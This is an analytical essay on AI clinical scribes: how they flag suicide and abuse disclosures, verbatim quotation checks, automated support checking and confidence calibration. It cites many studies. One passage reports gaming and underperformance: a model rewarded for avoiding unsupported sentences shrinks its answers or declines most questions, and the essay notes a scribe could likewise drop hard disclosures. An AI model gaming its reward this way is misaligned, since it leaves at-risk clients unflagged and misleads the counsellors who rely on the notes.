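Hospital screening gives some idea of real base rates. *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting* (Cotter, Noor and colleagues, 2026) analysed 76,924 ASQ screenings from the first year of screening patients aged 12 and over at an American medical centre. About 7% of those under 25 and 2.4% of older adults screened positive. But nurses had asked these patients directly, and one question covered past suicide attempts, however long ago. A scribe often records visits in which nobody asks, and Horowitz and colleagues write that patients "infrequently discuss suicidal thoughts and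 plans unless asked directly". In ordinary medical visits, the base rate could be well below 1%.

A low base rate also lowers the probability that a particular remark is a disclosure. Elkan derived a correction for moving a model from one population to another. Suppose developers train a model on conversations of which half contain a disclosure, and the model gives a certain remark an 80% chance of being one, or odds of 4 to 1. In a clinic where only 1% of conversations contain a disclosure, the same remark has odds of 4 to 99, or about 4%, which is below the 9% threshold. The correction assumes that disclosures sound the same in both places. Without the correction, a clinic that set a 9% threshold could flag remarks with a far smaller chance of being disclosures.

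Even so, flagging can be justified when most flags are false. With costs of 10 for a false flag and 100 for a missed disclosure, the 16% of flags that are true in the right-hand column is still above the threshold. The false flags there cost about 5,000 and the missed disclosures 500, compared with 10,000 if the scribe flagged nothing. Flagging costs more than not flagging only when fewer than about one conversation in 1,900 contains a disclosure.

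The calculation no longer favours more flagging when a clinic tries to catch the last few disclosures. Suppose that, at a base rate of 1%, a clinic resets its scribe to capture 99% of disclosures instead of 95%, and the rate of false flags rises from 0.5% to 5%. Over 100,000 summaries, the clinic gains 40 true flags and 4,455 false ones, so fewer than one in 100 of the additional flags is true. With a weight of 10 for each false flag and 100 for each missed disclosure, the extra false flags add 44,550 to the total, while the 40 extra true flags subtract 4,000. The formula can therefore be used to defend leaning towards flags, but only well short of recording every possible sign.

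### Alert fatigue

These calculations depend on readers treating the hundredth flag as seriously as the first. The main objection to frequent flagging is that people who see many false flags learn to ignore true ones. Hospitals have long had this problem, which researchers call alert fatigue, with software that warns doctors about drug interactions or reminds them of overdue tests.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) measured alert fatigue among 112 primary-care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

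In a study by Ancker and colleagues, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. A further 10% drop was associated with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The analysis adjusted for how ill the patients were, but it compared clinicians with one another and was not an experiment. The researchers also used repetition as a stand-in for uninformative alerts, because they could not review more than a million by hand, so the study is indirect evidence about false alerts.

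Familiarity alone did not seem to be the cause. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no pattern of declining acceptance over time. Earlier research is mixed on the effects of both time and the number of alerts. Their paper cites a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, and a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. A July 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, says that British hospital nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported larger losses of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10, though self-reports are weak evidence of cause.

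How much this applies to scribes depends partly on how many flags a clinician sees. The median clinician in New York had about 1,360 visits a year. If 0.5% of notes contained a false flag, that clinician would see about seven false flags a year, compared with more than 4,000 reminders. Seven flags are unlikely to overload anyone, but the share of flags that are true could matter more. At a base rate of 0.1%, the clinician would see roughly one true flag a year alongside the seven false ones, and could easily learn to expect flags to be wrong.

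A small loss of attention would cancel the benefit of the more sensitive setting. In the earlier example, that setting raises the number of disclosures the scribe flags from 950 to 990 out of 1,000. If readers followed up every flag before the change but only 96% of flags after it, they would still act on about 950 disclosures, and they would have thousands more false flags to read.

### Ranking and routing the flags

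Defenders of frequent flagging can reply that not every flag has to reach readers in the same form. Hospitals already rank other warnings. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, require hospitals to identify their most important alarm signals, based partly on the risk to patients if nobody responds.

Suicide screening also ranks positive results by urgency. A patient who answers yes to any of the four ASQ questions gets a fifth: "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself right now?" On the medical wards that Cotter and colleagues studied, any positive screen led to a request for a psychiatric consultation, but only a yes to the fifth question led to constant one-to-one observation. Among patients under 25, this put 282 in the urgent group and 1,089 in the non-urgent group. Among older adults, 804 were in the urgent group and 560 in the non-urgent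 group, so ranking saved staff less work.

A scribe could similarly alert the counsellor at once to an explicit statement of intent, and quote the client's weaker remarks in a separate list for review before sign-off. Nothing on the list would enter the record until the counsellor had confirmed it. The timing and form of alerts would matter. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* describes pop-ups as the least preferred way to get clinicians to accept alerts. Ancker and colleagues suggest removing repeats, which for a scribe would mean not flagging the same past suicide attempt after every session.

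The evidence that ranking works is still thin. The July 2026 review found that tiered alerts had proved feasible only in single-site studies. A real disclosure at the bottom of a list may also get no more attention than one the scribe left out. Indirect remarks, which a summary is most likely to lose, would probably rank lowest. A counsellor can correct a false flag by asking the client during the session, but if the list appears after the client has gone home, the counsellor has to decide whether a remark with a one-in-ten chance of being a real sign of danger is worth a phone call that evening.

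## The case for requiring the speaker's own words

A scribe can quote a remark so that a counsellor can review it. Under a stricter proposal, called verbatim grounding, a summary may state that someone is suicidal, abused or violent only if it also quotes the exact words in the source that support the claim.

If summaries had to include the speaker's own words, an AI scribe could not write only "Client reports suicidal ideation". It would have to add a quote such as "I think about killing myself" (client, 14 minutes in). If it found no such words, it would omit the claim or replace it with a question for the counsellor.

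Requiring each risk flag to quote the speaker lets anyone check the claim. The counsellor can compare the flag with the quote instead of searching an hour of transcript, and a clinician who reads the record a year later can see what the client said and may interpret it differently. An invented history of child sexual abuse, like the one an Alma therapist reported, would fail this check because the client had said nothing that could support it.

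### Why grave claims would get a stricter rule

The rule would block a lot of ordinary medical writing if it were applied to a whole note. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) includes a consultation with a patient who has stomach pain "mostly after I eat" and takes a drug called Zestril. An AI checker that accepted only explicit statements rejected "postprandial" pain, which means pain after eating, and lisinopril, the generic name for Zestril. It also rejected the diagnosis of a peptic ulcer because the doctor never named one. But the doctor ordered a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers, so the diagnosis was a fair reading of the conversation, and the test could help correct it if it was wrong.

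Statements about risk are different because putting them into clinical terms can settle a question that is still open. "Postprandial" means the same as "after I eat", but changing "I want it all to stop" to "suicidal ideation" adds a claim that the client is thinking about suicide, which is still uncertain. People may also act on that claim before anyone has asked the client about it. Requiring the speaker's own words adds only modest work, since few notes contain such claims. In the earlier example of 100,000 notes, with disclosures in 1% of conversations, the scribe raised about 1,450 flags.

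At least one scribe already applies a stricter rule to the treatment plan than to the rest of the note. The prompt in *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) tells the model to write an extremely detailed note in a clinical tone, but to include in the treatment plan only items "explicitly and verbatim stated in the transcript". *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026) used a prompt that limited the whole note to explicit statements and told the model to preserve uncertainty and to write "No information provided" for unsupported sections. Such instructions help only if the model follows them, so verbatim grounding adds checks that run after the model has written its draft.

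### From claim to checked quotation

The software begins by splitting the draft into single claims and marking the high-stakes ones. Marking them is easier than spotting risk in speech, because the draft tends to use clinical terms such as "ideation" and "abuse". A word list would still miss "did not feel able to go home". Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, list missed context as the main weakness of keyword-based crisis detection. The software can safely mark too many claims, since the only result is an unnecessary quotation. It should probably mark denials as well, because "denies suicidal thoughts" can do great harm if nobody asked about them.

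Next, a model picks out the words that are supposed to support the claim, and the software looks for them in the transcript using ordinary text matching, which needs no AI. *UniCoRn* (2026), a benchmark for document search, reports that this check was useful when language models were asked to copy evidence character for character. On some documents, the models slightly paraphrased or reformatted the text, and the check caught the changes. The team then had the models give passage identifiers and rebuilt the evidence from those. A scribe could do the same by numbering every turn in the conversation, so that the model returns a number and the software copies the words.

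The software must then check that the words support the claim on all five attributes described earlier: polarity, person, time, certainty and speaker. It attaches the speaker label and the time from the transcript. If a check fails, it withholds the claim or downgrades it, for example to a quotation without a clinical term.

Here is the invented client's summary, "Client reports suicidal ideation and a previous attempt", run through those steps:

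| Step | "Suicidal ideation" | "A previous attempt" |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the claim | High-stakes | High-stakes |
| Extract a quotation | "I want it all to stop" | "tried it last year" |
| Match it to the transcript | Passes | Passes |
| Check that it supports the claim | Fails: "Not like that" follows, and the client never names suicide | Fails: the subject is "My brother" |
| Attach speaker and time | Client, with the time of the remark | Client, with the time of the remark |
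| Decide | Quote the whole remark and suggest asking what the client meant | Record that the client said "My brother tried it last year" |

Both quotations match the transcript exactly, but both claims are wrong. Exact matching is good at stopping fabricated flags. If the summary had added that the client had a plan, the model would have had nothing to quote. Distorted flags get through because they start from something the client really said, so catching them depends on checking whether the quotation supports the claim. If that check works, the counsellor gets a better note than the original, one that keeps the brother's apparent suicide attempt and shows that nobody established what "it" meant.

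The order of the steps also matters, because a model that writes the claim first may then search for words to justify it. In *AegisVox* (2026), a study of privacy in recorded clinical speech, the system fixes a list of single clinical facts, each with its source quotation, before the model writes the note. The prompt requires the model to use only those facts, cite at least one for every item, copy the quotation byte for byte, and preserve negation, uncertainty, time and speaker.

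### Teaching a model to quote

Research on quoting began with systems that answer questions. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that wrote an answer and then quoted a web page or a document the user supplied. Contractors judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to verify all of it. The team trained the model on the good examples, then used reinforcement learning to adjust it towards higher scores, which were based on the contractors' preferences.

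After brief training on examples, GopherCite quoted perfectly about 75% of the time. To guarantee an exact match, the team used constrained decoding, which let the model continue a quotation only with the text that came next in a real passage. GopherCite could also decline to answer. On one set of factual questions, its answers were plausible and supported 80% of the time, and 90% when it skipped the third of questions where its confidence was lowest. A scribe that withholds unsupported claims similarly gives up some coverage for accuracy.

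Menick and colleagues acknowledged that GopherCite chose its answer before its quotation, and that nothing ensured the quoted passage was the reason for the answer. The model could also pick misleading evidence from a reliable source. They concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true", which also applies to a summary that quotes a client who hides what she feels.

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, showed that a model could be trained to quote more often without human ratings. Their method, Quote-Tuning, has a model write several answers to a question and scores each by the share of its 25-character sequences that appear in Wikipedia. It then trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in a pair of similar length. One model's average score on questions like those it had trained on rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. But the model was quoting from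 memory, whereas a scribe has to quote a conversation it has never seen before.

*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found that the strongest models of the time could mostly copy reliably from a supplied text. The exception was a set of long documents, and the transcript of an hour of therapy is also long. Smaller models still have trouble. In *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on contracts, scientific articles, code and random sequences. The models sometimes replaced a word in the middle of a passage with a plausible alternative, or kept going past the point where the quotation should have ended. The team's add-on, CopyGen, controls when to start copying, how far to go and when to stop, and it raised the share of exact copies by about 35% relative to the unaided models.

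A copied passage may still be the wrong one. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had two models attach a quotation to every claim in their answers. For one model, constrained decoding raised the score for finding the right passage from about 13 to 55 out of 100 on general questions, but only from 6 to 17 on biomedical ones. That model's quotations also became less similar in meaning to the claims they were meant to support, though the other model's became more similar.

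Some developers avoid generating quotations. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) trained a small model to mark which words in a research paper answer a question, so the model cannot rephrase them.

A model that answers more accurately does not necessarily cite better evidence. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked models whether contracts supported or contradicted fixed statements. Training a small model on the correct verdicts alone raised the share of its citations that appeared word for word in the contract from 59.7% to 72.9%. But across six systems, accuracy and the quality of evidence were only weakly related. The most accurate commercial model they tested, GPT-5.2, was no better at finding the right passages than the small model before its training.

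Training a model to answer correctly may not make its citations more faithful if the reward doesn't depend on them. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents with the models they were trained from and found no measurable gain in citation faithfulness, which had never been part of the reward. In *RSAT* (2026), which trained models to reason about tables, removing the reward for faithful citations cut one model's faithfulness score from 0.977 to 0.117, while its answers stayed about as good.

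Developers can reward a model for making claims that its cited text supports. *DR Tulu* (2025) gave its research assistant 1 for a fully supported claim, 0.5 for a partly supported one and 0 for an unsupported one. A claim that needed a citation but lacked one also scored 0, and a claim that needed no citation scored 1. A rule that requires quotations only for grave claims has the same structure, since both require evidence for some claims and not for others.

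A model rewarded for avoiding unsupported sentences can learn to write less. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a model trained this way that came close to a perfect score. Its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, it copied far more, and the share of expected correct answers that appeared in its text fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. When the researchers penalised copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. An AI scribe trained this way could learn to leave out difficult disclosures, since an empty note contains no unsupported claim, so its training would also have to penalise missed disclosures.

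### Checking support automatically

Language models can now judge whether a text supports a claim about as consistently as clinicians do. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on summaries of hospital stays. The system splits a summary into statements and retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the patient's record for each one. A language model then labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. In one example, a patient had septic shock and was intubated, and the summary gave worsening shock as the reason for the intubation. VeriFact rejected this because the record showed that doctors had intubated the patient for a procedure.

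For the test, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians on each statement. VeriFact agreed with their combined verdict on up to 92.7% of the statements from AI-written summaries. Fox and colleagues give the figure in the final publication as 93.2%. The highest agreement among the clinicians was 88.5%.

These figures are encouraging, but most of the statements they cover were correct. In the summary that Chung and colleagues print, VeriFact judged 27 of 30 statements to be supported. If that is typical, a checker that approved everything would score about 90%. When at least one clinician called a statement unsupported, the three agreed only about a third of the time. If that figure is the share of clinician pairs that agreed, it is what we would see when one clinician objects and the other two do not, since only one of the three pairs would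 agree. Clinicians could easily disagree in this way about whether a client's words support "suicidal ideation".

VeriFact also compares a summary with the record, which it treats as true. If an earlier scribe added a suicide attempt that never happened, VeriFact could approve every later summary that repeats the error. To check a summary against the speaker's own words, the checker would have to compare it with the transcript of the conversation instead.

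The result also depends on what counts as support. Vachhani and colleagues had a language model check AI-written notes on 100 consultations. When it accepted only explicit statements as support, it flagged 35.2% of claims on average. They then told it to accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw, and gave it medical reference material. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human reviewers flagged. They conclude that strict checking mostly penalises sound clinical reasoning.

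That conclusion suits their employer, the scribe vendor Augnito. Similar averages also do not prove that the model and the reviewers objected to the same claims. The lenient checker accepted a suggestion to consider a specialist referral, which the doctor had never mentioned, because guidelines recommend it. Ontario's evaluators counted a referral as invented if nobody had mentioned it. The sample note in the paper also gives the patient's age as 54 and his smoking history as "15 pack-years", a measure that multiplies years of smoking by packs per day. The printed transcript contains no age, and the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years.

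To measure how much the standard matters, Fox and colleagues had the same model review 1,295 possible errors twice. It confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. They argue that neither standard is the correct one and that an error rate means little without the instruction used to produce it.

For risk claims, the case for requiring the speaker's own words is stronger than these overall rates suggest. A rule that accepts any reasonable inference from a patient's symptoms might well accept "suicidal ideation" for a client who is low and wants everything to stop. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, which compares consent documents written by AI and by physicians, identifies the main danger in the AI versions as plausible inferences presented as established facts about the patient. A scribe could require the speaker's own words for claims about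 suicide while still allowing reasonable inferences about complaints such as heartburn.

### When an exact quotation misleads

Exact matching compares the note with the transcript, so it cannot detect an error in the transcript. The threat to "kill the schools" that a speech recogniser created would pass, and so would a sentence the recogniser invented during a silence. The quotation marks could make the error more misleading by presenting it as the client's own words. A wrong speaker label has the same effect, since the software would attach it to the quotation as proof of who spoke.

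The usual reply is to link each quotation to the recording, so that the counsellor can listen to those few seconds. This would catch most misheard words and wrong labels if somebody listens and the clinic still has the audio. The links would not help later readers who see only the written record. They also would not help with a disclosure that the speech recogniser dropped, because the transcript would contain nothing to link.

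A quotation can also be accurate but too short. "I want to kill myself" is an exact extract from "I'd never say I want to kill myself". Software that tolerates small differences between a quotation and its source adds another risk. Yeginbergen and colleagues tested a repair step that replaces an inexact quotation with the closest passage in the source if the two share at least 70% of their distinct words. If "I don't want to kill myself" were misquoted as "I want to kill myself", the two would share five of six distinct words, or 83%, so the repair would restore the missing "don't". But the claim based on the misquotation would remain unless the software checked again whether the quotation supported it.

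Extra instructions may not fix such mistakes. Nayakanti and colleagues added three plausible decision rules to a prompt to stop a model from confusing support with contradiction, but the rules corrected none of the errors. The researchers describe this as a single observation, not a controlled study.

Showing more of the conversation is a better remedy. If the software always quoted the client's full turn, with the turns before and after it, the counsellor would see "Not like that". A retraction twenty minutes later is harder to catch, because the software would have to find the later remark and recognise that it concerns the same thing, and should then show both. The *AegisVox* prompt tells the model to record the final state after corrections, which is right when a speaker corrects "thumb splint" to "wrist brace". But somebody who discloses violence at home and then takes it back may be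 frightened, so the counsellor needs to know about both.

### Disclosures that no single sentence supports

Many disclosures don't fit into one quotable sentence. The simplest example is a "yes" to "Have you thought about ending your life?", where only the counsellor has mentioned suicide. *ACL-Verbatim* discards marked passages shorter than 10 characters, and Yeginbergen and colleagues required at least 20, so either minimum would exclude the answer. A scribe would need to quote the question and answer together and label each speaker.

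Other disclosures build up over a session. A woman may mention that her husband keeps her bank card, later that she has stopped seeing her sister, and later still that she has to be home by four. Each remark is innocent on its own, but together they could describe a controlling relationship. The checker in *ASCRIBE* (2026), a study of Thai clinical notes, accepts evidence from several parts of a conversation, and a scribe could likewise quote all three remarks. The software would still be inferring abuse, because none of the remarks states it.

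Hints have the same problem. "You won't have to worry about me after Friday" could be about suicide or about moving house. A child might say "He plays the secret game when Mum's at work". A strict checker should reject "reports suicidal intent" and "discloses sexual abuse", because neither speaker said so. But leaving out the remarks themselves would be a serious mistake. The child's exact words may be the most useful part of the note, and a paraphrase could destroy their value.

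The harm from such rejections depends on whether the software withholds a failed claim or downgrades it. In the earlier example with disclosures in 1% of conversations, the scribe raised 950 true flags and 495 false ones. Suppose the checks stop 90% of the false flags but also 10% of the true ones. With the same illustrative harm weights of 10 for a false flag and 100 for a missed disclosure, withholding these claims prevents about 4,500 units of harm from false flags but adds 9,500 from missed disclosures. Withholding reduces total harm only if the checks stop fewer than about 5% of the true flags. When only 0.1% of conversations contain a disclosure, there are far fewer true flags to lose, and withholding reduces total harm unless the checks stop nearly half of them. The case for withholding is also stronger if a false claim written as fact does more harm than a weight of 10 implies.

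Downgrading hints instead of discarding them all avoids much of this loss. The software could put the quotations on the separate review list described earlier and label any inference as its own. The note would still follow the strict rule, but this brings back the problem of a long list that nobody reads carefully.

The list can include only remarks that the software identifies as important. Verbatim grounding checks only claims already in the draft, so if the scribe misses the child's remark, there is no claim to check. VeriFact has the same limit. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that language models checking notes were close to chance at detecting omissions.

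A rule that accepted only the client's own words would exclude non-verbal disclosures. If a client nods when the counsellor asks "Has he hit you?", the transcript contains only the question. The counsellor can say "You're nodding" aloud, which gives the scribe something to quote, but the summary still couldn't report the abuse under this rule because those are the counsellor's words.

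## The case for stating the claim with its uncertainty marked

When a client answers "Has he hit you?" with a nod, a scribe could include the claim in the draft and visibly mark it as uncertain, rather than report violence as fact or leave it out. The note could read "Possible disclosure of violence, 31 minutes in. No audible answer. Confirm or delete."

On this view, a scribe can state a possible risk as fact, leave it out, or mark it for a person to check. Marking suits claims that are too weak to state as fact but too serious to leave out, which probably describes most hints of risk.

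### When marking costs least

The earlier calculation compared stating a claim with leaving it out. Adding the third action takes one more number, c, the cost of having someone check a marked claim. Suppose for now that the check always happens and always settles the matter. As before, p is the probability of a real disclosure, and C_FP and C_FN are the costs of a false and a missed flag. The expected costs are:

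- leaving the claim out: p × C_FN
- marking it: c
- stating it as fact: (1 − p) × C_FP

Marking a claim as uncertain has a lower expected loss than leaving it out when p, the probability that the claim is true, is above c / C_FN. It has a lower expected loss than stating the claim unmarked when p is below 1 − c / C_FP. With the earlier losses of 10 for a false flag (C_FP) and 100 for a missed one (C_FN), and a loss of 1 for a check (c), a scribe should mark any claim with a probability between 1% and 90%.

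| Probability that the disclosure is real | Leave out | Mark | State as fact | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 | 9.95 | Leave out |
| 5% | 5 | 1 | 9.5 | Mark |
| 20% | 20 | 1 | 8 | Mark |
| 50% | 50 | 1 | 5 | Mark |
| 95% | 95 | 1 | 0.5 | State |

The old threshold of 9% falls inside this range, so it no longer determines whether to state the claim or leave it out. At that probability, either choice has an expected loss of about 9, compared with 1 for a check. Marking the uncertainty is worthwhile at some probabilities unless the loss from a check exceeds about 9.

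The range narrows as checks take more effort. A question during the session takes very little, but if the client has gone home and the check means a phone call, c might be 3, and the range shrinks to between 3% and 70%. The upper limit rises if readers act on a false statement without asking. If that raises the harm from a false flag to 100 as well, and c is 1, a scribe should state a claim without marking uncertainty only when its probability is above 99%.

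The bottom of the range is harder to defend, because 99 in 100 claims at 1% are false and the formula doesn't account for alert fatigue. A clinic would probably want a lower limit well above 1%.

### If nobody checks

For the remark with a 20% chance of being a real disclosure, omitting the claim carries a loss of 20, and stating it without a mark carries a loss of 8. If readers disregard marked claims they don't check, each unchecked claim also carries a loss of 20, so marking is better than stating only if readers check at least 63% of the marks. If they instead treat an unchecked claim as fact, the loss is 8, the same as without the mark.

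A check can also reach the wrong answer, since a frightened client may deny something true. If checks wrongly dismiss one real disclosure in ten, the expected loss from marking a claim rises from 1 to 1 + 10p, and the top of the range falls from 90% to 45%. Above 45%, stating the claim outright has a lower expected loss than marking it. But a scribe that stated such claims as fact would be wrong about many of them. A better solution is to let the counsellor leave a claim open as well as confirm or delete it, so that the note keeps both the original remark and the denial.

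### Estimating the probability of one claim

The rule needs a value of p for each claim. The simplest way to get one is to tell the model to attach a number to every risk statement it writes. The number may be wrong, and models without special training tend to be overconfident. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. GPT-4.1-mini's average stated confidence was 91%, and its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 84 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash answered far more questions correctly, but its calibration error was still 50 points. These models are now about a year old, and most conversations are easier to interpret than those questions are to answer.

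A model can fail completely on rare claims and still score well on the usual measure of calibration. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a disclosure, a model that gives every conversation a probability of zero has a calibration error of only 0.1 percentage points, yet it misses every disclosure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that standard metrics also fail to detect systems that take actions at very low probabilities.

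Another method runs the model several times and measures how far the outputs agree. Semantic entropy (Farquhar and colleagues, 2024) groups the outputs by meaning, so that "suicidal thoughts" and "thinks about ending her life" count as the same claim. If P_i is the share of outputs in group i, the entropy is −Σ P_i log P_i. It is zero when every output means the same thing and rises as the meanings diverge. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, cite semantic entropy as an effective way to separate invented claims from factual ones. Repeated runs are slow, and *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) describes training a model to state an entropy-based estimate directly.

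Agreement across runs shows that a model is consistent, but it can be consistently wrong. A scribe that attributes the brother's suicide attempt to the client on every run has an entropy of zero. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed possible errors that an automatic checker had flagged in four arms of an experiment. Agreement was informative but not conclusive, since 56% of the items flagged in all four arms were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one.

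Detecting rare claims also takes many runs. If a faint hint appears in only one draft out of 20, there is a 77% chance that none of five runs will include it.

Conformal methods turn a score of either kind into a rule with a statistical guarantee. Developers collect documents whose errors they already know, score every claim, and find a threshold at which few enough errors go undetected. If new documents come from the same population, the rate of undetected errors will on average stay within the chosen limit. This holds even if the scores are inaccurate, though more claims will then fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

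*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) says that most earlier methods rejected a whole response when uncertainty was high, and that a 2024 method by Mohri and Hashimoto removed individual claims. For risk statements, removal has the same drawback as withholding every claim that lacks a quotation. A system can also weaken a claim, for example by changing "a previous attempt" to "mentioned a suicide attempt".

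### Flagging inventions and omissions together

CARE leaves the draft summary unchanged but marks in red any of its sentences that the source may not support. It marks in blue any source sentences that look important and are missing from the summary. Unlike verbatim grounding, it can therefore point to a disclosure that the summary never mentions.

A language model grades each summary sentence five times as supported, partly supported or unsupported, and the software flags those with a low average. The model also grades every source sentence for its importance and for whether the summary covers it. The thresholds come from calibration documents that a stronger model, GPT-5, has labelled. For unsupported sentences, CARE uses the threshold that raises the fewest flags while satisfying:

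n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration documents, R is the share of them in which at least one unsupported sentence escapes, and α is the limit the clinic has chosen. For omissions, CARE limits, with 95% confidence, the average share of each document's omissions that stay hidden. The two omission thresholds have to be calibrated together. Calibrating importance alone and then adding a test for coverage left between 19% and 50% of omissions hidden, which broke the limit on all five sets of documents.

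Bedi and colleagues set both limits at 15%, and the average results stayed within them on all five datasets. On conversations between doctors and patients, CARE flagged about four sentences per note and 15 of the 52 sentences in an average transcript. It caught 88% of the unsupported sentences and 89% of the omissions, as judged by GPT-5's labels. Longer documents needed far more review, and on hospital discharge records CARE had to show the reader about two-thirds of the source.

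The team then had three clinicians complete 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE's marks. The share of omissions brought to the clinicians' attention rose from 50% without the marks to 79% with them, and a review still took about 11 minutes. The 79% counts everything that CARE highlighted, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60%, which could have been chance. They also edited flagged and unflagged hallucinations at similar rates, so the study doesn't show that the red marks led to more corrections, as the three-action rule assumes they do.

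CARE's guarantee is also weak for risk statements because it averages over all documents. If one note in 100 contained an invented risk flag, CARE could miss all of them and use up only one of its 15 percentage points. A clinic could set a separate limit for risk claims, but to keep unflagged inventions to 1% of notes with a risk claim, the formula requires at least 99 such notes for calibration, even if the checker makes no mistakes on them. For missed disclosures, CARE's stricter test would require about 300 conversations that contain one. If only one conversation in 1,000 does, somebody would have to search roughly 300,000. Actors could record the conversations instead, but the guarantee would then hold only for conversations like the actors'.

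Bedi and colleagues leave severity-based penalties to future work. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) tested such penalties on questions about medical images, giving errors on the most consequential questions nine times the weight of errors on the least consequential. This roughly halved the share of work that the models could handle within the error limit on one dataset, though the share rose slightly on another.

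### Why models guess

All these methods work on a model whose training has already shaped how it handles uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers have taught models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a small chance of being right is worth making. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. A test that counted only the correct facts in an AI-written note would also reward guessing.

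Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is above t. A 50% target gives a penalty of 1 point, and a 90% target gives a penalty of 9.

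The three-action rule fits this scheme. In the worked example, a scribe should state a claim without a mark only if its probability is above 90%. Compared with marking the claim, stating it unmarked avoids a loss of 1 for the check if the claim is true, and adds a loss of 9 if it is false (10 instead of 1). This 9-to-1 ratio is the scheme's penalty for a 90% target. The scribe needs a second target, of 1%, for choosing between marking a claim and leaving it out.

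Kalai and colleagues accept that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This objection is strong for a general chatbot but weaker for a scribe, whose developer knows that the output will be a clinical or social work note and can ask the people who use it how much harm each error would do.

### Training a model to report its confidence

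In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give a confidence, q, with each answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between q and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A wrong answer with 90% confidence scores −0.81, and one with 10% confidence scores −0.01. They proved that the best strategy under this reward is to choose the answer most likely to be right and report the true probability that it is right.

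"Beyond Binary Rewards" tests RLCR, a training method that rewards a model for accurate confidence as well as correct answers. It used a model with 7 billion parameters and questions that required information from two paragraphs, one or both of which were removed from many of the examples. An AI scribe similarly lacks information when an answer is inaudible. Ordinary training produced a model with a calibration error of 0.37, and RLCR cut this to 0.03 with almost the same accuracy, 62% against 63%. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21. That is a large improvement, but therapy sessions are very different from quiz questions, and a gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy would still be serious in a note about suicide.

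RLCR is also poorly suited to small probabilities. Reporting q when the true probability is p lowers the model's reward by (q − p)² on average. If a remark has a 4% chance of being a disclosure and the model reports zero, it loses only 0.0016, even though a scribe should mark that remark under the three-action rule.

Wu and colleagues tested a reward that puts more weight on probabilities near zero and one. They also extended confidence training to the separate claims in an answer. Their system highlights doubtful claims rather than removing them, because removing one step from an argument can make the rest incoherent. On very hard mathematics problems, the chance that a correct claim had a higher confidence than an incorrect one rose from 62% to 79%.

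Such training may not make a model right more often. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that it mainly made the model uncertain when it was wrong, instead of confidently wrong. That would be useful in a scribe that marks doubtful claims, because a fabricated flag would reach the counsellor marked as doubtful.

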